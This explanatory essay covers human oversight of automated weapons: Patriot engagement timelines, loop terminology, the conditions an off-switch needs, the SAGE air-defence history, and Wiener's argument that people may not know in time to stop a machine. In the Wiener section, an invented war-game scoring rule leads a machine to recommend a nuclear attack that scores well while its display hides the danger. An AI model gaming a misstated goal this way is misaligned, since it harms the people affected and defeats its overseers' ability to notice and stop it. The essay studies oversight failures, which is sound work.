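# Human control and the off-switch problem in automated military decisions

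## Delegated decisions about force and off-switches: the basic terms

Armed forces delegate parts of the decision to use force to machines. A radar and its computer may find an approaching aircraft, classify it as hostile, choose a missile and fire it, while a soldier approves the shot, watches it, or plays no part. Commanders usually give an assurance that a person can step in. The off-switch problem is how far that assurance can be relied on. It goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's objection in 1960 that the power to stop a machine is useless unless people can tell in time that they should use it.

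### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a Patriot battery, a US Army unit with ground-based missiles for shooting down aircraft and other missiles, is guarding an airfield. Something is flying towards it, low and fast. It could be a cruise missile or a friendly jet returning with a broken radio. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides the battery's response into fixed steps: surveil and detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

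A radar can detect an object of possible military interest without a soldier doing anything at that moment, but people have already decided what it can detect. Patriot's radar covers a sector rather than the full circle, so someone chose the direction it faces, and crews sometimes switch their radars on and off to make them harder for the enemy to find.

Tracking means recording the object's successive positions, and it leaves a person almost nothing to decide. Identification involves much more judgment, since the battery has to establish whether the object is friendly or hostile, what type it is, and whether it is real or a decoy. Software can do this by rule, for example by checking whether the object answers a coded radio challenge or is flying at a height and on a heading reserved for friendly aircraft. Patriot has a manual identification mode, in which an operator decides, and an automatic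 one, in which the operator mostly watches the result. Identification is difficult in either mode, and the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives one reason: friend and enemy may fly the same type of aircraft.

Next the software predicts where and when the object will strike and pairs it with a launcher. According to an older Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, Patriot's programs identify which tracks are hostile and threatening, rank them in the order the system should engage them, and show operators the result. At this step, humans mostly contribute a prioritized list of places to defend, which the senior commander approved beforehand.

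In semi-automatic mode, the system then waits for the operator's command to fire. In automatic mode, it fires by itself, but the operator can override any engagement. The crew or the system then assesses the result and fires again if the object is still flying and time allows.

How much a person can do at any step depends on the time available. In an illustrative case, the radar detects the object 30 kilometres out, flying straight at the airfield at 250 metres a second. The interceptor, launched from the airfield, averages 1,000 metres a second. Planners also use a keep-out range, the minimum distance from the defended site at which a hit still prevents the damage, which here is 5 kilometres. The object crosses that line 100 seconds after detection and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, which leaves 95 seconds from detection to the last useful launch. Identification, threat evaluation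 and any human hesitation must all fit within those 95 seconds.

If a crew fires at 50 seconds, its missile meets the object 14 seconds later, and the crew can spend 10 seconds looking at the result and still have time to fire a second missile. If the crew takes another 30 seconds to check the identification, it fires at 80 seconds. After the same 10-second look, it learns the outcome at 98 seconds, too late to fire again. The check therefore removes the chance of a second shot, even if the crew never stops an engagement.

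### Kinds of machine, and where the person stands

An automated system carries out a task by rules that people fixed in advance, without a person performing each step. A learning system is a machine shaped by data or experience, so its makers did not write every rule it follows. If the battery's software labels the object hostile because it is fast, off the reserved route and silent on the radio, an engineer can point to the rule that produced the label. If the software instead learned to label objects from thousands of recorded radar tracks, there may be no such rule.

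This difference is separate from how much people hand over. A fixed-rule system can have complete freedom to fire, while a learning system may only make suggestions. Anews, a Turkish news channel, similarly notes in a November 2026 explainer that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence, though AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Patriot works this way in semi-automatic mode, when it ranks the tracks and waits for the operator's decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description even with an operator at the console. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing such weapons, counts weapons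 with a supervising operator as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further input.

The other common vocabulary describes a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle of finding, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it, as would happen if the battery's crew left it in automatic mode and walked away. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones.

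The same hardware can fit more than one term. A Patriot crew moves from in the loop to on the loop by changing modes. Just Security gives a newer example, the Altius drone, which its American maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop.

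Three complications are worth having in mind, because they cause a good deal of confusion.

- Being in the loop does not imply being able to stop. A soldier who fires a Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch, chose the target and was fully in the loop. Once the missile leaves the tube he has no further say.
- A person can approve a group. The Department of Defense still calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the operator selected a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class, such as one model of aircraft, does not qualify.
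- Air defenders use "autonomous" in a second sense. For the U.S. Army, a firing unit operates autonomously when it has lost all communications with higher headquarters and must decide for itself. Its soldiers may be approving every single shot.

The last case also shows that loops can be nested. Under what the Army calls decentralised control, a higher headquarters watches the battery and intervenes only by exception. The battery's operator can be in the loop for each missile while the headquarters is on the loop for the battery. Official usage also shifts. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that separates systems in which a human initiates actions from systems in which AI does so under human monitoring. States in the arms talks still dispute the definitions.

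### Deciding in advance

A commander can also delegate without changing the weapons' mode, by deciding in advance where, when and at what they may fire. Air defenders do this with a weapons control status, which a commander declares for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army uses three statuses. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on orders from higher command. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything not positively identified as friendly.

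If the battery cannot identify the jet with the broken radio, the jet lands under weapons tight, but the battery may shoot it down under weapons free. The radar picture and the software are the same in both cases. The difference is an order that somebody gave earlier, perhaps hours earlier, without knowing that this jet would appear.

A commander may also limit delegated authority by type of target, letting a junior officer authorise shots at drones but keeping the authority over shots at piloted aircraft. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within limits of time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

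Automatic mode still involves a human decision. A person has authorized attacks on any object of a certain kind, in a certain zone, until a certain hour. This decision is less specific than approval of one attack. According to Anews, the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The quality of the decision therefore depends on how well the commander foresaw what would enter the zone. A narrow zone over an empty sea with a short time limit requires little foresight, while a wide zone under a civilian air route requires a lot.

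### What an off-switch needs

Here, an off-switch is any means of stopping a machine's action after it has begun, including an abort command, a veto or a return to manual control. Examples include the operator's override in automatic mode and the Army's emergency order "hold fire". On "hold fire", units stop shooting and must also keep missiles already in flight from intercepting, "if technically possible". On "cease engagement", units stop the firing sequence, but missiles already in flight may continue to the target. If a crew hears "cease engagement" when its commander meant "hold fire", it may still destroy a friendly jet.

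For an off-switch to prevent harm, five things have to be in place.

1. There must be a sign that something is wrong. The friendly jet appears on the screen as a hostile track, because that is how the software has classified it. Unless another cue contradicts the symbol, such as a flight plan or a call from the control tower, the operator has nothing to react to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, accordingly treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues of risk or faulty behaviour.

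2. There must be a person who understands the sign. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) asks for more than knowledge here: the overseer must also be in command of himself (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and motivated to do the job properly. An operator who sees an odd altitude reading but does not know what it implies is little better off than one who never saw it.

3. There must be time before the point of no return, the last moment at which stopping the machine still prevents the harm. In the example, the crew that fired at 50 seconds has at most 14 seconds in which to notice the mistake, decide, and get an order to the missile. The Department of Defense builds this condition into its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". How much damage is acceptable, the definition leaves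 open.

4. There must be a working channel to the machine. A Patriot missile needs support from the ground radar while it flies, so some link to it exists after launch. With a Stinger the point of no return is the trigger pull. Enemy jamming can also cut the links between a headquarters and its batteries, and a battery that has lost contact goes on under the last rules it received.

5. The stop must not itself be disastrous. If the crew shuts down the battery because it is misreading friendly jets, the battery also stops shooting at cruise missiles.

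The off-switch works only if all five conditions hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the off-switch would work about 59% of the time. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a heavy raid shortens the time available, tires the crew and brings jamming.

The research frameworks group these conditions differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* has two headings, monitoring and intervention, and monitoring includes awareness of what each possible intervention would cause. That is close to the fifth condition, but an operator who knows that a stop would be disastrous may still have no better option.

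### Missed faults and false stops

A supervisor with an off-switch can make two kinds of error. In a missed fault, the machine is wrong and the supervisor does not stop it, as when a battery fires at a friendly jet and the operator lets it. In a false stop, the machine is right and the supervisor stops it, as when the operator mistakes a cruise missile for a jet and stops the battery from firing, and the missile hits an airfield. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) traces the two errors to opposite attitudes. People who rely too heavily on a system fail to detect its errors, while people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. The first attitude is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

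If a crew is told to be more suspicious and stops more readily on the same evidence, it will miss fewer faults but make more false stops. Only better evidence, or more time to use it, can reduce both kinds of error.

Whether the operator should stop the machine depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong about this particular track, *M* the harm from a missed fault and *S* the harm from a false stop. Stopping does less expected harm than letting the machine go on when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the operator should stop the machine when he thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a false stop would let a missile hit a crowded airfield, and that would be ten times as bad as losing one jet to a missed fault,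 he should stop the machine only when he is more than about 91 per cent sure that it is wrong.

A defender under attack has further reasons to fear the false stop. The U.S. Army expects enemies to launch more missiles than a defence can engage, to send different weapons from several directions at nearly the same moment, and to put air-defence units high on their target lists, so a crew that hesitates may be killed. The Department of Defense also allows for this danger in its policy. It tells designers to minimise failures, but adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

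The attack also changes *p*. Suppose software correctly flags every hostile object and wrongly flags 1 per cent of friendly ones. In a raid with 40 missiles and 5 friendly aircraft, roughly one hostile label in 800 is wrong, so an operator who overrides the software on a hunch will nearly always make a false stop. In a quiet week when 2,000 friendly aircraft and one missile pass, the same software produces 21 hostile labels, 20 of them on friendly aircraft.

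## The debate over automating North American air defence, 1940–1961

An anti-aircraft shell in the Second World War took many seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner had to aim where the bomber was going to be. In 1940 Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began designing a predictor, a device to calculate that position. Simpler predictors calculated it as if the aircraft would fly on in a straight line. Wiener and Bigelow assumed that a pilot under fire would swerve, but only within limits set by his aircraft and his own reactions, so his recent movements gave statistical information about his next ones. Their method weighted the aircraft's past positions to minimise the forecast's average squared error. They treated the gunner in much the same way, as a mechanism that sees an error and corrects it, which made pilot, aircraft,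 gun and gunner parts of one calculable system.

The predictor never went into service, and Wiener later warned against machines of this kind. But within ten years other scientists at MIT were proposing to use computers for the air defence of North America.

### How many bombers a defence had to stop

Nuclear weapons raised the standard that air defence had to meet. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a thesis on how MIT won the Air Force over to computers, begins its account with the engineer Louis Ridenour's 1946 essay "There Is No Defense". Traditional air defence aimed to shoot down about 10 per cent of a raiding force, but Ridenour pointed out that even a defence that destroyed 90 per cent would let through enough atomic bombs to wipe out cities.

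Air defence became urgent when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. That December the US Air Force set up a committee under George Valley, an MIT physicist, to study the problem. Its members visited radar stations and found crews working much as they had in the Second World War. Operators read blips off radar screens and telephoned them to neighbouring stations, and airmen marked the aircraft in grease pencil on large plexiglass sheets. A jet bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so if a report took two minutes to get from the screen to the board, the mark was 30 kilometres behind the bomber.

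Valley wanted a digital computer that could take in radar reports and calculate aircraft positions as fast as they changed. MIT had one, Whirlwind, designed by Jay Forrester. It had started as a flight simulator for the Navy, which was by then cutting the project's budget. By September 1950 Whirlwind could receive radar data, process it and show the result on a screen.

MIT's leaders were wary of founding a laboratory based on one small committee's findings and insisted on a broader study first. That study, Project Charles, began in February 1951 with 28 scientists and engineers, only 11 of them from MIT's faculty. *The Birth of SAGE*, by the Air Defense Command's historian, McMullen, quotes the group's report. The group knew of no new invention "comparable with radar" that would solve the problem, but it expected a lot from high-speed computers and thought an automated system covering one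 region of the country could be working by the end of 1956. The Air Force accepted the advice, and MIT founded the Lincoln Laboratory to carry it out.

In the summer of 1952, some thirty scientists from inside and outside the laboratory met to consider the next steps. Their Summer Study estimated that existing and planned defences would have a kill probability, the chance of destroying any given attacking bomber, of 20 per cent at best. With a concentrated effort and some expected breakthroughs, the scientists hoped to raise it to 60 to 70 per cent. They asked for a line of warning radars across the far north, better interceptors and missiles, and "fully automatic communications" for controlling the defence. McMullen puts the cost of these improvements at several billion dollars, while Rozee follows the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, who put it at 16 to 20 billion.

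General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, thought this a poor use of money. He told a congressional committee in March 1953 that a defence that stopped 25 per cent of attackers was already highly capable. Carl Spaatz, an American bomber commander in the Second World War, had told him that if his formations consistently lost 4 per cent of their aircraft, morale would collapse and the bombing would have to stop. In the Battle of Britain, Vandenberg added, the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent. He wanted to spend scarce funds on the bomber force because he thought the threat of retaliation would keep the Soviet Union from attacking.

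The wartime figures don't apply well to nuclear attack. A crew that faces a 4 per cent loss on every raid has roughly a 36 per cent chance of surviving 25 raids, which is why small losses wore down the bomber fleets of the 1940s. An attacker with nuclear weapons may need only one raid. Suppose 100 bombers attack with one bomb each. A good defence by Vandenberg's standard would let 75 through, while the Summer Study's best hope, stopping 65 per cent, would let 35 through. Preventing those 40 nuclear explosions would matter a great deal, but the remaining 35 would still be a catastrophe. No defence on offer therefore removed the need to deter the attack, which was the stronger part of Vandenberg's case.

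*The Emerging Shield*, the Air Force's official history (Schaffel, 1991), shows that he came to value early warning because it would give American bombers time to take off. But he distrusted the hope of sealing off the sky with an "automatic defense based upon the wizardry of electronics".

Each camp suspected the other's motives. *Fortune* magazine claimed in May 1953 that four prominent scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, had plotted to make air defence so strong that the country could do without an atomic striking force. An Air Force Reserve officer wrote the article, and Schaffel finds no tenable evidence for the charge. But the Summer Study was hardly neutral. Rozee quotes a participant who admitted that they all knew the conclusions they wanted to reach.

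### Michigan, MIT and the decision to build

The Air Force could also choose a system proposed by engineers at the University of Michigan, who wanted to adapt a display system that the Royal Navy had developed for its ships. Their system would send data between control centres automatically and give controllers analogue devices, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, to help plot the courses of bombers and interceptors. About 25 local centres would keep control of the fighting, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory's plan would concentrate it in fewer than ten.

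General Benjamin Chidlaw, whose Air Defense Command would have to use whichever system the Air Force bought, preferred Michigan's design. He did not object to the Summer Study's aims, but he thought its automated control system was too far off, and he wanted something that would work by 1955. He called the Lincoln plan "rather nebulous". RAND, the Air Force's research institute, similarly thought Lincoln's plan was more promising for the 1960s and Michigan's for the near term.

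Accounts of the proposed schedules conflict. According to Schaffel, Lincoln's staff promised to begin operating in 1955, a year earlier than Michigan's forecast. But in a discussion decades later, which Rozee cites, Forrester said that Lincoln had asked for perhaps ten times Michigan's money and five times its time. The first sector of the Lincoln system opened in June 1958, so Chidlaw was right to doubt the 1955 date. It is impossible to say whether Michigan would have kept to its schedule, because the Air Force cancelled its project.

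The Air Force dropped Michigan's design in April 1953 without any technical finding that it was worse. In January, James Killian, MIT's president, had written to the Secretary of the Air Force to complain about the competition and say that MIT was ready to withdraw. The Air Force had already spent a lot of money on MIT's laboratory and could not find the same expertise elsewhere. General Earle Partridge, who ran the Air Force's research command, told Chidlaw in May that the decision had been made "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Schaffel calls Killian's letter a power play, and the timing supports that interpretation.

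It was still undecided whether to build a system after one had been chosen. Two committees reported on air defence that year, and neither gave a clear answer. The first, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, concluded in May that the bomber force was the country's principal defence but that air defence still had to become much better, and that no crash programme was needed. The Alsops announced that Kelly had confirmed the scientists' warnings, while *Fortune*'s writer called the report an impressive rebuttal of them.

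The second committee, under the retired general Harold Bull, went further in July. It called existing plans inadequate and endorsed most of what the Summer Study had asked for. McMullen puts its cost estimate at 18 to 25 billion dollars over five years, while Schaffel puts it at 34 billion, about eight times the 4.3 billion then budgeted for a year's improvements. President Eisenhower had been elected on a promise to cut spending. Among his advisers, the Vice President and the Secretary of State wanted more air defence, while the Treasury, the budget director and the Secretary of Defense opposed it.

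In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device, and opposition inside the administration largely dissolved. In October the National Security Council approved a programme that included automatic data handling, at an expected cost of 20 billion dollars over five years. The computer had not changed since July, but a bomber that got through could now do more damage.

### How SAGE divided the work

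In 1954 the Air Force renamed the Lincoln design SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. "Ground environment" was the Air Force's term for the radars, communications and control rooms that supported aircraft from the ground. Each sector had a direction center, a windowless concrete building with two very large IBM computers.

Equipment at each radar site turned echoes into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines to the direction center. The computer there combined reports from several radars with those from ships, aircraft and offshore platforms, and joined successive positions into tracks. It showed the tracks as symbols on the operators' consoles. An operator could select a track by holding a light-sensitive pointer against the screen, then request more information or give an order. When an officer assigned an interceptor to a track, the computer worked out a course to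 the target and sent it to the aircraft by radio.

| Step | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Turned radar echoes into messages and transmitted them | Ran the radars and dealt with clutter and jamming |
| Tracking | Joined reports into tracks and predicted the next position | Started or corrected tracks that the program handled badly |
| Finding height | Passed requests and results between centre and radar | Took the measurement on a separate radar |
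| Identifying | Compared tracks with filed flight plans | Decided whether a doubtful aircraft was hostile |
| Choosing a weapon | Showed which weapons were available and could reach the target | Committed a particular weapon to a particular track |
| Guiding | Calculated the course and transmitted it | Watched the interception; the pilot could depart from the course |
| Attacking | Homed in on the target, in the case of an unmanned missile | Attacked, in the case of a piloted interceptor |

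The "semi" in the name refers to the right-hand column. The computer took over calculation and bookkeeping, while officers kept the two judgements on which an attack depended: whether the aircraft was hostile and whether to send something against it. An official description that Schaffel quotes speaks of combining "the talents of man with the best aptitudes of machines". SAGE kept what would now be called a human in the loop, but the officer who gave the approval was relying on a display generated by the computer. If the program had joined two aircraft into one track or lost a flight plan, the console would still show a clear symbol.

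The Air Force bought the computers in pairs, at 11.8 million dollars a pair against 6.3 million for one, so that the second could take over if the first broke down. The spare protected against hardware faults such as a burnt-out valve, but not against mistakes in the program, because both machines ran the same one.

Writing the program was the hard part. Rozee puts it at close to half a million lines of instructions, at a time when very few people knew how to program. In 1956 the laboratory admitted that it was nearly a year behind on the master version. The first computers also had too little memory and could follow only about 100 tracks at once, when the Air Force had specified 400. Partridge, by then in charge of continental air defence, still wanted the system immediately, arguing that even a degraded SAGE was a vast improvement on grease pencils. The Air Force kept postponing completion,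 partly because some of its officers wanted to see the first centres work before paying for the rest.

The Air Force also had too few skilled officers to control interceptors. In 1954 the Air Defense Command had 988 officers assigned to the job and judged only about half of them fully qualified. The work consisted largely of waiting, often at remote stations, and many left it as soon as they could. This shortage weakened the case for reserving the critical judgements for human beings, since that design depends on having people who are good at making them.

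SAGE also guided BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile that Boeing had developed with researchers at the University of Michigan. The Air Force regarded the missile as a pilotless interceptor. In a test in August 1958, a computer in Kingston, New York, directed a BOMARC launched from Cape Canaveral, about 1,600 kilometres away, towards a simulated bomber over the Atlantic. A ground computer steered the missile for most of its flight, and its own radar guided it the rest of the way.

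A piloted interceptor brought one more person close to the target before any weapon exploded. The pilot could sometimes see that a suspected bomber had rows of passenger windows, though at night or in cloud he relied on the ground controller's directions and his own radar screen. The BOMARC missile had no pilot, so the decision to launch became the last point at which a person had to agree. Air-defence commanders had planned for 4,800 missiles at 40 sites, but after tests in which BOMARC usually fell short of the standards set for it, the Air Force deployed fewer than 500 at ten sites, two of them in Canada.

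### Nuclear weapons and authority given in advance

The Air Defense Command first asked for nuclear weapons of its own in 1952. Its guided missiles had to hit a bomber or pass extremely close to it, and according to intelligence reports, Soviet crews would be able to jam their radar guidance. A nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber from farther away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in 1954, and by January 1957 two bases held interceptors and stocks of the Genie, a rocket with a nuclear warhead. That July an aircraft fired one over the Nevada desert while several volunteers stood underneath, to show that the weapon was safe to use above populated areas.

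The first Genie rockets had no guidance. Nobody could steer them away or call them back after firing, so any check on their use had to come before then.

Formally, that check was the president, who alone could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Air defence left little time to ask him. A bomber that crossed a radar line 300 kilometres from its target would arrive in 20 minutes, and in that time crews had to track and identify it, launch an interceptor and reach it. White House papers declassified decades later show that in 1956 Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States when waiting for his decision would have prevented an effective defence.

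The president delegated this authority to people, and no computer could release a nuclear weapon. But the delegation worked much as a weapons control status does for a missile battery. The president had authorized the use of nuclear weapons, possibly years before, without knowing which aircraft the decision would apply to. The commander only had to decide whether a particular track was a hostile aircraft, and relied on SAGE's picture and the officers who read it to do so.

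Schaffel notes that safety rules also severely restricted realistic training with nuclear rockets, so crews who might have had to act within minutes could not fully rehearse doing so.

### Was this a debate about judgement?

The debate can partly be read as a contest between officers who defended human judgement and scientists who wanted a computer to run the air war. Chidlaw praised the Michigan design for its "optimum application of human judgment". Harry Goode, who directed the Michigan work, kept automation modest partly because he thought the Air Force would find such a system easier to accept and use. Rozee argues that the amount of automation in the Lincoln plan overwhelmed many officers, and cites the historian Paul Edwards's view that men trained in human command found a machine that analysed a battle and issued orders suspicious at best.

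Most of the evidence, though, suggests that Chidlaw's complaint about the Lincoln system was that it would come too late to defend against bombers. In his sentence about human judgement, he also asked for "maximum automaticity". More tellingly, rather than stop the system, he wanted its designers to turn to defence against intercontinental missiles, which fly many times faster than bombers and leave people far less time for judgement. He is unlikely to have proposed this for the more automatic system if his main worry had been machines making decisions.

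Vandenberg's objection concerned money and what defences can achieve, and it would have applied equally to a system run entirely by hand. The Summer Study used "fully automatic" to describe communications, meaning that machines would pass the data along, and did not propose that machines should choose when to shoot. The Soviet test led to the decision to build, and Killian's threat to withdraw settled the choice between MIT and Michigan. A good part of Rozee's evidence that officers disliked computers comes from the 1985 memoir of Valley, who had won the argument and enjoyed recounting it. In the memoir he compares his Air Force colleagues to the knights in Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*.

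The closest thing to a dispute over who should decide to fire came later, between the Army and the Air Force. The Army ran the anti-aircraft guns and short-range Nike missiles, and the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to each battery. Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's batteries, refused in December 1955. He argued that if an enemy jammed SAGE's radars or cut its telephone lines, batteries used to receiving targets from it would have no adequate way to divide targets among themselves. Two months later, he wrote that information from the Air Force would help his crews, but detailed control would "most certainly degrade" their weapons.

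Mickelsen was defending his service's independence and the budget for a rival control system called Missile Master, but his technical point was good. Rozee even says that SAGE never worked, because enemy bombers could easily have jammed its radars. That is hard to establish for a system that never faced an attack, but the weakness was real, and a battery with its own radar and procedures offered some protection if SAGE's radars were jammed.

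Air Force pilots had the opposite fear. They believed that Army gunners tended to shoot at anything in the air, "sorting them out on the ground later", and might shoot down an interceptor that chased a bomber into their area. The pilots saw central control as protection against the gunners' hasty judgement. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave each side part of what it wanted. SAGE would control all the weapons, and the Army would keep Missile Master to relay SAGE's commands. The two systems sent data at different speeds, 1,300 and 750 bits a second, so engineers had to build a converter before they could test the arrangement.

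So cost, feasibility and rivalry account for most of what generals and scientists discussed before SAGE existed. Delegation became a practical question once crews began using the system. In the old control rooms, information had arrived slowly enough for crews to confer before deciding. SAGE delivered it too fast for that, and a RAND study found that experienced crews very quickly tried to bypass the central computer and work as they had before. RAND saw no malice in this and recommended teaching crews more about computers, programs and their own importance to the system.

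That treats the crews' distrust as a lack of education, and much of it probably was. But a crew that goes back to its old methods also keeps a second way to track aircraft that doesn't depend on the program. Training crews to give up those methods may make them faster and will lead to fewer false stops, but it doesn't help them notice when the computer has drawn a track wrongly.

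## Wiener's argument about turning machines off, and Samuel's reply, 1959–1964

Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959 about machines that work too fast for the people in charge of them. The first SAGE centres were already tracking aircraft over North America. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener returned to the subject in a 1961 book chapter and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on technology and religion.

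Wiener argued in 1961 that to turn a machine off effectively, we must know whether "the danger point has come", and that having built the machine does not guarantee that we will know this. He was answering a reassurance he had heard many times, that learning machines cannot put us in any new danger because we can turn them off whenever we like.

In the 1960 article he compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. Unlike a paralysed man, the patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he no longer feels what position his body is in, so he cannot tell that he is starting to fall and cannot stand up. An operator who has a working off-switch but cannot tell when to use it is in the same position.

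### The argument in steps

Wiener never set the argument out in order, and each of the three texts has parts that the others lack. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Turning a machine off prevents harm only if someone does it before the point of no return.
2. Nobody has a reason to turn it off without information that harm is coming, and enough time to understand that information.
3. A machine can act faster than people can take in such information and think it through.
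4. The people who design and operate a machine may not understand how it reaches its conclusions, at least while it is still running.
5. A machine carries out the goal that people gave it, even where that goal differs from what they want.
6. A machine may therefore be heading for disaster while the people in charge have a working switch and don't know that they should use it.
7. So when people cannot count on stopping a machine in time, they have to get its goal right before they start it.

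Steps 3, 4 and 5 are Wiener's three grounds for worry: the machine is too fast, its reasoning is opaque, and people have stated its goal wrongly. A badly stated goal might cause harm, which people then fail to prevent because the machine is too fast and opaque. Wiener often treated the three together, but they call for different remedies.

Wiener wanted machines to have off-switches, and he did not claim that they always fail. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. But he argued that the handle is not enough, because the passenger also has to see the tree.

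### Too fast, too opaque, or aimed at the wrong thing

Speed is the simplest of the three. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though his brakes work. Even a slow machine can do harm if the warning takes longer to arrive than the harm takes to happen. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The bottles come off the line slowly enough for anyone to count, but they reach his warehouse before news of the market reaches him.

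Wiener's main example of opacity was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who became his best-known critic. The program scored each possible move using weighted features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights so that positions common in won games would score higher.

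*God and Golem, Inc.* gives sample weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, which might be 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, and another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. Under the first set, the moves score 10 and 7, so the program plays the first move. Under the second set, they score 9 and 12, so it plays the second move. If the program arrives at the second set by itself, its play changes without any programmer choosing the change.

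According to Wiener, the program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and Wiener concluded in 1960 that such machines escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion goes too far, because Samuel could read the weights at any time and could switch the computer off. His defeats do show that he could not work out, during a game, where the program's moves were leading. The argument depends on this narrower point, since an operator with an off-switch has to judge where the machine's actions are leading while there is still time to stop them.

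People can also catch up. Wiener reported that Samuel, who was no expert, studied the game a little more and began to win again. His recovery may not have lasted, because Burck (1964) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program consistently beat him. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he worried that they may do so long after the machine has finished its task.

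The remaining ground, a wrongly stated goal, applies even if the machine does nothing unexpected. Wiener illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. They had not thought to specify in their wish that their son should live.

Wiener thought the same could happen with nuclear war. A learning machine improves by reviewing past results, but a country could not survive enough nuclear wars to train one. Its designers would therefore have to train it on war games, as armies train officers. A game needs a scoring rule, and Wiener thought that if the rule didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine could win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country.

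Suppose, as an invented example, that the rule awards three points for every enemy missile base destroyed and deducts one for every city lost at home. An immediate attack destroys 30 bases and loses 40 cities, for a score of 50, while staying at peace scores zero. The machine applies the rule correctly and recommends the attack. A commander who judged the plan by its score would also see nothing wrong with it. A wrongly stated goal can therefore both cause the danger and hide it, if the operator's warning display measures success by the same rule.

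Wiener had little evidence that any government was planning to let a machine decide when to start a war. He wrote in 1960 that non-learning machines were "probably already in use" in this field, and in 1964 that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering learning machines for it. SAGE left the decision to attack to officers. But Wiener's argument applies to any automated action that people may need to stop, not only to starting a war.

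Wiener presented the danger mainly as one of learning machines, but it does not depend on learning. Two of his best examples, the bottle factory and the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", do not learn anything. The broom fetches water until the boy who set it to work nearly drowns, because he doesn't know the words that stop it.

| Ground | Machine with fixed rules | Machine that learns |
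|---|---|---|
| Too fast | Applies fully | Applies fully |
| Opaque reasoning | Applies partly: an engineer can trace the rule, but seldom during an engagement | Applies more strongly: the program changes, so old tests describe an earlier version |
| Wrongly stated goal | Applies fully: the machine follows a bad rule exactly | Applies more strongly: the machine may find a way to score well that nobody thought to forbid |

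The most important practical difference between a fixed program and one that keeps learning is in testing. Wiener noted that a program with fixed weights has a rigid style of play, so a trick that beats it once will beat it every time. This weakness in a checkers player is useful in a weapon, because a fault found in an exercise will recur under the same conditions, and engineers can trace and remove it. If the machine kept learning, they would have to test it again after each change. Fixed rules do not make a system transparent, though, since no officer could have read through SAGE's program while a bomber was approaching.

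### Five seconds late

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. An air-defence system detects an object, wrongly classifies it as hostile and fires an interceptor 10 seconds after detection. The interceptor flies for 12 seconds, and the operator can destroy it at any time before it hits. The point of no return is therefore 22 seconds after detection.

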